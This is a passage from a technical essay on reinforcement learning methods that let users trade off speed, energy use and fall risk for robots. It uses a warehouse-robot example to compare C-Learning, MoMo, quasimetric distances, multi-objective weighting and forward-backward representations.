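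LoLA judges each attempt by the rewards the agent collects over a fixed number of steps, plus the pretrained value of the state it ends in. With a discount factor of 0.98, that final value has a weight of 13% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 250. Leaving it out made little difference. Over 100 steps, the agent would cross the ramp and incur its full cost, so the late ramp that defeats a one-step penalty would not be a problem for LoLA.

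The time distance itself may help little in learning a new cost. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compared training from the same pretrained policy with and without a pretrained value function. Across six tasks, the pretrained values gave little or no benefit, and in several they slowed learning. Sikchi and colleagues, however, found that pretrained values often softened the initial drop in performance, but they froze those values and trained a small network to correct them.

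*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained policy was more than twice as sample-efficient as training from scratch, after 100,000 transitions were used to choose the starting task vector. Both approaches reached about the same final performance.

Some users can't write their reward down and can only react to what the robot does. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) had the agent try the task vectors that looked most promising given the rewards so far. Within 5 episodes (5,000 steps, each with a reward), it matched the standard method's performance with 50,000 labelled samples. When they gave older rewards less weight, the agent could also follow a target speed that changed during the run, which would suit a user whose λ changes.

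This is fast because the agent only searches among behaviours it has already learned. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, tried a similar method on a nine-by-nine grid. They note that if an agent's features describe position but not speed, it has no need to explore different speeds. With such features, a user who wants a gentler robot cannot request one through any task vector.

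The feedback also has to measure what the user cares about. *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026) focuses on robot data with only a yes-or-no label for success, because richer feedback is much harder to obtain. With that label, a rough trip that succeeds scores the same as a gentle one. Energy is easier to measure because a meter can supply a reading at every step. A user might also demonstrate a gentle trip instead of defining a numerical penalty for roughness, but one demonstration probably won't be enough. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) found that a single demonstration gave a pretrained robot the rough outline of a task, but that the robot needed practice to become reliable.

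Falls are too rare for an agent to learn about them in a few tens of episodes. If the robot makes 20 practice trips along route A, where the risk of falling is 4% per trip, there is a 44% chance that it never falls. On route C it would fall about once in 1,000 trips. An agent that adapts this quickly could easily conclude that the ramp is safe. To learn otherwise, it would have to practise for longer and fall repeatedly.

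### The options side by side

| Method | What it can change | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | The route | A graph of places, with the energy or risk of each leg | The robot still hurries along every leg |
| Energy penalty on each action | How hard the robot pushes, and the route within the planner's horizon | A model of the coming steps and their energy use | It misses costs beyond the horizon, and the robot may stall in front of those it sees |
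| Charge as part of the goal | The route and the way the robot moves, within an energy budget | Charge in the state and in the training goals, and a log that includes gentle driving | No one can add it after pretraining, and it doesn't cover falls |
| Further training | Whatever the reward measures and the agent can learn to do | Thousands of practice steps with rewards | Skills can get worse at first, and rare falls may not occur during practice |

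## Can pretraining leave the trade-off open?

A user can ask the robot to arrive with charge left in its battery only if an engineer included battery charge in the state before pretraining. The engineer can also train one network on many trade-offs, so that the user can pick one later. Researchers have tried this by varying a limit on steps, a safety setting or the weights on several costs. Others train agents that can be given almost any reward after training.

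### A limit on steps

*C-Learning* gives the network a number h alongside the state, action and goal. The network estimates C(s, a, g, h), the highest probability with which any policy can reach g within h steps if it starts by taking action a in state s. This is 1 if the agent is already at g, and 0 if it isn't and h is 0. Otherwise,

C(s, a, g, h) = the average over next states s′ of [max over a′ of C(s′, a′, g, h − 1)].

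The recursion picks the agent's best action after averaging each action's value over its chance outcomes. For example, the portal works one time in three and otherwise drops the agent into a pit. If the agent enters it with 3 steps left, its probability of reaching the goal is (1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × 0 = 1/3. From the start, the best probability is 0 with fewer than 6 steps, 1/3 with 6 to 39, and 1 with 40 or more, which is enough to walk. The recursion holds for every goal and every number of remaining steps h, so a recorded transition can train the network on any combination of the two, whatever the recorded agent was trying to do.

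*C-Learning* also proves that a longer limit never lowers the probability of reaching the goal. A user can therefore find the smallest h that is reliable enough by repeatedly halving the range. In the warehouse, the robot's probability of reaching the shelf is 96% within 10 steps, 99% within 14 and 99.9% within 20, so a user who requires at least 98% gets 14 steps and route B. On a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, the agent took a risky direct path when it had 6 steps and a safer detour when it had 24.

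Under a deadline, arriving late counts the same as falling into a pit. Suppose the agent has exactly the 40 steps it needs for the walk and loses one to a slip at the start. With 39 left, walking scores 0 and the portal scores 1/3, so the agent takes the portal and accepts a two-in-three chance of the pit rather than arrive one step late. *C-Learning* describes choosing h from a safety threshold, and if the agent repeats that choice at every step, it sets h to 40 again after the slip and keeps walking. A very generous limit causes a different problem. Arriving early earns nothing extra, so an agent with 200 steps left can wander for 160 of them.

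An engineer could add an energy budget as another input and subtract each step's energy from it, just as the recursion subtracts one step from h. If route B were closed and the robot had 16 steps and 25 units of energy, it would take route D, which it would not choose under any exchange rate. But the network would have to learn a probability for every combination of steps and energy.

Two methods from 2026 also cover many horizons, but they predict a policy's behavior rather than choose its actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) trains a model that takes any number n and directly samples where a policy will be n steps later. Survival Value Learning estimates the whole distribution of arrival times. A user could use these predictions to reject a policy that is likely to be late, but changing n doesn't change the policy.

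### A safety setting

For the same start and goal, *MoMo* (May 2026) plans different waypoints depending on a setting Δ, which runs from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (most risk-tolerant). It learns from recorded trips in which every step has a cost that rises as the agent gets closer to an obstacle. Each trip's label is the average cost over the worst tenth of its steps. *MoMo* then puts these labels on a scale from 0 for the most cautious trip in the log to 1 for the riskiest.

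Averaging cost over the whole trip would hide the difference between cautious and bold agents, because both spend many steps far from any obstacle. The published formula is meant to avoid this but doesn't always. It averages the costs at or above the cutoff for the worst tenth of steps. If fewer than a tenth of the steps have any cost, the cutoff is 0, so every step is included and the label becomes the ordinary average. Five steps at a cost of 1 therefore give a raw label of 1 in a 40-step trip and 0.01 in a 500-step trip. In either case, the label measures closeness to obstacles, not the probability of a fall.

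An encoder ψ turns each state into a short list of numbers, 4 for a moving point and 24 for a four-legged ant. Training pulls together states that follow one another on a trip and pushes unrelated states apart. The setting Δ changes the result in two places. A small network converts Δ into a scale and a shift for each hidden layer of the encoder, so a spot beside an obstacle can be close to the goal on the bold map and far from it on the cautious one. The setting also changes a matrix that predicts where on the map the agent will be later:

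A_Δ = A₀ + U(Δ)V(Δ)ᵀ.

All settings share A₀. U and V have only two columns each, so for the ant, Δ controls 96 numbers instead of all 576 matrix entries.

After ideal training, the score

exp(−½ ‖A_Δ ψ_Δ(s) − ψ_Δ(g)‖²)

is proportional to how much likelier g is to follow s on a trip with label Δ than to turn up by chance. The exponent contains a squared distance, which can break the triangle inequality, so this geometry isn't a quasimetric. Its advantage is that the planner can find all the waypoints (usually 12) by solving one set of linear equations. It then replaces each solution with the nearest recorded state.

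The table shows the rank correlation between Δ and the average cost of the planned waypoints. A correlation of 1 means the cost rises with every increase in Δ. The last three columns are baselines that add Δ to the state as an extra number. One then uses the same contrastive learning, one uses a linear compression of the state (PCA), and one uses a representation of time distances (VIP).

| Task | Risk levels in the data | MoMo | Contrastive | PCA | VIP |
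|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, four obstacles | 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 | −0.95 | −0.32 |
| Point, smooth cost map | 4 | 0.99 | 0.85 | −0.81 | −0.57 |
| Point, indoor scene | 3 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.67 | −0.98 |
| Drone | 4 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Ant (29 dimensions), indoor scene | 3 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −0.65 | 0.87 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

MoMo doesn't always score highest, but its waypoints matched recorded trips about as well as those of a planner with no safety setting. For some baselines the error was 29 to 39 times as large. In the contrastive baseline, two states from the same trip always have the same label, so the network can match them by label alone and learn little about which states lead to which. Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. The total cost of PCA's plans differed by only 0.01 between the two ends of the scale, yet its correlation was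 −0.95, which is strongly in the wrong direction.

These costs are for planned waypoints, not for trips that an agent completed. An ordinary goal-reaching policy would have to travel between the waypoints, and it would still aim to reach each one quickly. Choosing Δ = 0.5 also doesn't specify how many extra steps a user would accept for a given reduction in risk, and adding one very reckless trip to the log would change what 0.5 means.

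The log has to contain trips at several levels of caution. For the point and the ant, the researchers produced these trips with a route planner that used three or four different penalties for closeness to obstacles. They also assumed that any trip that took extra risk got there more efficiently. Real logs will break this assumption. A clumsy driver who scrapes the shelves and arrives late gets a high Δ, so a user who asks for speed may get clumsy driving instead.

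### An exchange rate inside the quasimetric

MoMo imitates trips with similar labels, whereas a quasimetric method searches for the best route that the recorded steps allow. No published quasimetric method appears to take an exchange rate between speed and safety as an input, but an engineer could build such a method from existing parts.

Zheng and colleagues use one encoder for states and another for state–action pairs, and put both outputs into the same quasimetric formula. Suppose both encoders also receive λ. The engineer trains the network as in Wang and colleagues' QRL, pushing distances up on average, but draws a new λ for each batch and imposes

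d_λ(s, (s, a)) = 0 and d_λ((s, a), s′) ≤ 1 + λ × energy

for every recorded transition. The triangle inequality then holds at every λ. The distance from a state–action pair includes the cost of the action, so a robot that minimises it has a reason to release its brakes. The log also needs no preference labels, because a step that used 5 units of energy supplies a limit of 3.5 at λ = 0.5 and a limit of 6 at λ = 1.

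The ideal d_λ is *concave* in λ, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. At an exchange rate halfway between two others, the combined cost of the best route is the average of that same route's combined costs at the two outer rates. The best route at each outer rate has a combined cost no higher than this route's, so d_λ at the middle rate is at least the average of its values at the outer two. The slope of d_λ is the energy used on the best route (14 units at λ = 1, for route B). Because d_λ is concave, this slope never increases as λ rises, so a robot that minimises the combined cost exactly never uses more energy when the user gives energy more weight.

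Concavity also limits how wrong the distance can be at rates between those the network has learned well. Suppose the network is accurate at λ = 0, where the distance is 10, and at λ = 4, where route C gives 68. At λ = 1, the distance must be at least 24.5, the value on the straight line between these points. It can be at most 32, because route C is still available and has a path cost of 32 at that rate. An engineer can penalise the network for predicting distances outside these limits.

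Estimating the energy from the slope is less reliable. If the network's distances at λ = 1 and λ = 1.1 are each wrong by 1%, the estimated energy can be wrong by nearly 6 units out of 14. A wider gap between the two values of λ reduces this error, but the route may change between them.

The sum of a time distance and λ times a separate energy distance is a poor basis for choosing actions, but it could speed up training. The sum never overestimates the true cost, so it meets the condition that Valieva and Banerjee set for a shaping potential.

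With QRL's constraints, this design still ignores risk. An engineer could instead start from the successor distance and multiply the value of arriving by γ^(1 + λ × energy) at each step, instead of by γ. The triangle inequality still holds, for the same reason as before. At λ = 1 and γ = 0.995, routes A, B and C have lengths equivalent to guaranteed costs of 48.1, 30.0 and 32.2, so the robot takes B. At γ = 0.999, the equivalent costs are 80.8, 38.0 and 33.0, so it takes C. A network with both λ and γ as inputs would let the user weight energy and falls separately, but discounting would still favor gambles on arrival time, and the network would still need very accurate values when γ is close to 1.

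### Weights on several costs

Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids the trouble with slopes by learning a separate total for each cost. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained a policy of this kind for a simulated lorry on a three-lane motorway in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*. The policy chooses among eight actions, such as changing lane or lengthening the gap to the vehicle ahead, and simpler controllers carry them out. It has three rewards, all measured in money. One is the revenue from a completed trip minus the cost of any collision, and the other two are the driver's pay and the cost of energy. The policy takes three weights as inputs, so an operator can adjust it when wages or electricity prices change.

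Training on every possible set of weights would waste effort, so Pathare and colleagues use a search called *linear support*, which exploits the shape of the best totals. In the warehouse, an engineer would first train at λ = 0 and at a very high λ, finding routes A and C. Both routes total 26.7 at λ = 5/9, where an undiscovered route could improve on them most. Training there finds route B, with a total of 21.8. Route B ties with A at λ = 0.25 and with C at λ = 3. Training at those two rates finds nothing better, so the search stops after five rounds, having found every route that is best for some λ.

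Pathare and colleagues report that their policy trades off the objectives smoothly and can change driving style without retraining. However, their lorry always has the same goal, to reach the end of a stretch of road. The policy takes preferences as input but can't be given a new kind of goal, the reverse of a standard goal-conditioned policy. Because safety has an adjustable weight, an operator can also lower it and treat a crash as less serious than it is. Pathare and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking some unsafe manoeuvres whatever the weights.

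An agent can also receive weights and fail to act on them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used three games to compare an agent that took weights as inputs with two that ignored them. The field's most common score, *hypervolume*, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes an agent's results match or beat. In a battle-arena game, an ordinary agent with no preference input, which users therefore could not steer, scored higher (1.33) than the agent with the input (0.37).

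They then varied the weights and measured the rank correlation between each weight and the reward it was supposed to increase.

| Game | Correlations for the three rewards |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87 (combos), 0.73 (dropping pieces), 0.70 (rotating pieces) |
| Battle arena | 0.74 (experience), 0.52 (deaths), 0.06 (towers) |
| Snake | 0.96 (deaths), −0.16 (food), −0.66 (corpses) |

In Tetris, all three weights had the intended effect. In the battle arena, the weight on towers had almost no effect, and in Snake, a higher weight on corpses went with a lower reward from them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward was badly designed. The way they varied the weights may also explain some of these results. With three weights, raising one can coincide with a shift in the balance between the other two, so even a perfect agent might not show a perfect correlation between a weight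 and its reward.

The test is cleaner when the cost includes only time and energy, because concavity guarantees that an optimal agent's energy use never rises with λ, the weight on energy. Before trusting a robot's energy setting, a buyer can send it to the same shelf at ten values of λ and measure the energy it uses. If energy use rises with λ by more than chance would explain, the robot isn't minimising the intended cost.

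### Any reward after training

All these inputs represent costs that the engineer chose in advance. *Successor features* leave more open by storing what a policy will encounter and weighting it later. Suppose the engineer picks two features of each step, its duration and its energy. For each policy, the network learns the expected total of each feature. Ignoring discounting, these totals are (10, 30) for route A, (14, 14) for B and (20, 12) for C. The cost of a route at any λ is then its total duration plus λ times its total energy. But a user who cares about noise can't include it in the cost if it isn't among the features.

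*Forward-backward representations* learn their own features. They start from the discounted number of visits that a policy will make to each state s′ after taking action a in state s. Multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value for any reward on states. A full table of visits would be huge (a million entries per policy and action for 1,000 states), so two networks approximate it:

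visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′).

Here F and B each produce a list of d numbers, ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the data, and z is the task vector, also d numbers long, which picks one policy from a large family. For a reward r, the value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z_r, where

z_r = the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data.

During training, the policy with label z learns to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. A user who sets z to z_r therefore gets the best policy for r, if the approximation is exact.

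To charge for energy, the user can set the reward to 1 at the shelf, 0 elsewhere, minus λ times the energy associated with each state. The average splits into two parts, so

z = z_shelf − λ × z_energy.

The user calculates z_energy once from recorded energy readings and can then change λ with one subtraction. In BFM-Zero, Li and colleagues combined rewards in a similar way on a real humanoid, for example to make it walk backwards with its arms raised.

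But energy use often depends on the action as well as the state, and B usually covers only states. If dragging the brakes and releasing them lead to the same states, z_energy assigns them the same cost. The engineer would have to add the motor current to the state or train B on actions too.

The length of z, d, also affects performance. Li and colleagues trained versions of BFM-Zero with different values of d and averaged the results over two training runs. The average score on new rewards rose from 214 at d = 32 to 273 at 256 and 307 at 512, then fell to 252 at 1,024. On some tasks where the largest version did badly, searching for a better z brought it level with the smaller versions or above them, so it had the skills but the averaging formula had not produced a z that used them. A short z tends to capture broad patterns of movement and lose fine detail, which could include a steep ramp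 that lasts five steps or one unguarded stairwell.

BFM-Zero also has a short horizon. It uses a discount factor of 0.98 and issues 50 commands a second, so energy used five seconds from now has a weight of 0.6%. That horizon is long enough for choosing a gentler way of walking, but a user who wants a gentler route across a warehouse would need a separate planner.

The data used to calculate z can also change the result. Li and colleagues found that samples of human motion gave better policies for ordinary walking, and that the agent's own experience gave better ones for crouching and turning. With a reward for standing still, a few of the random samples led to very poor policies.

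### Limits on energy, and penalties no one can switch off

The standard forward-backward method handles only rewards that add up over time, and in practice its policies don't choose actions at random. It therefore can't meet a limit on average energy when doing so requires the robot to mix two routes. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to any differentiable function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

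They add a bonus for randomness during training. The direction of z still describes the task, but its length now sets how random the policy is, from completely random at length 0 to deterministic at length 1. They prove that, with unlimited capacity and exact training, for any such function the resulting family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best one. To find it, they draw 1,024 values of z, estimate the states each policy would visit and the actions it would take there, and keep the policy with the best score. Because this search samples actions as well as states, it could also penalize releasing or dragging the brakes.

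Bagatella and colleagues tested their method in a toy environment, where the agent jumps once to a point on a plane and stays there. On a task with a constraint, the standard method scored 0 and theirs averaged 0.65, but with a margin of error of 0.52 over three training runs. Their method needed a separate generative model to predict where each policy would go, and scored 0 without it. They tested exploration and imitation on simulated walking bodies, but not constraints, so it is still unknown whether a legged robot could keep to an energy limit this way. The limit would also apply only to the average over trips, so a single trip could exceed it.

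Some costs never reach the user's reward at all. In BFM-Zero, the policy learns to maximise

F(s, a, z) · z + a bonus for human-like motion + 0.02 × a value for safety penalties.

The six penalties have weights of 10 for pushing a joint to its limit, 4 for rolling the ankles, 2 for slipping feet, 1 for the robot hitting its own body, 0.4 for badly angled feet and 0.1 for abrupt changes of command. They apply whatever z is. Removing them made little difference in simulation, and some scores improved, but the real robot became highly unstable. A user who could turn them off would therefore discover the danger only on the real robot.

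A fixed minimum of caution is sensible for a machine that can break itself, but the fixed weights also prevent a user with a tray of glassware from asking for more caution. Because the penalties have their own value network, Li and colleagues could have varied the 0.02 weight during training and given it to the policy as an input, with a minimum that no user could go below.

### What the log has to contain

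How late an engineer can choose a cost depends on the design. MoMo needs the cost of every step before training, and so does a quasimetric with λ as an input. A forward-backward agent can accept a new cost after training if someone can calculate it from the recorded states. A method that limits the number of steps, such as *C-Learning*, doesn't require measuring any other cost, but its training data must include failures. If a warehouse deletes the logs of trips that ended in a fall, *C-Learning* will estimate that every route is safe.

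The data must also include slow and cautious behaviour. If every recorded trip from the dock to the shelf took route A at full speed, C would still be 96% with 20 steps allowed, because the data would contain no evidence of anything safer. The distance would be 10 + 30λ at every λ, and a forward-backward agent could not have learned route C. MoMo rescales its labels to run from 0 to 1 however similar the trips are, so its safety setting would select among accidental differences between equally hurried trips.

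Methods that combine steps from different trips can learn from less complete data. For a quasimetric with λ as an input, the robot needs to have made each gentle movement at some point, but not to have completed a gentle trip to the shelf. An agent that practises in a simulator can also create its own gentle experience if it sometimes moves slowly while exploring. An engineer can encourage this by sampling a new exchange rate for each practice trip, as multi-objective methods commonly do with their weights.

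Estimating a route's risk takes far more data than measuring its energy use, because one trip is enough to measure energy but not to estimate the probability of a rare fall. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%, an engineer needs about 3,000 trips along the route without a fall. At 20 steps per trip, that is 60,000 steps for a single route, and a robot that always takes the fastest route will never collect this data for a slower, safer one.
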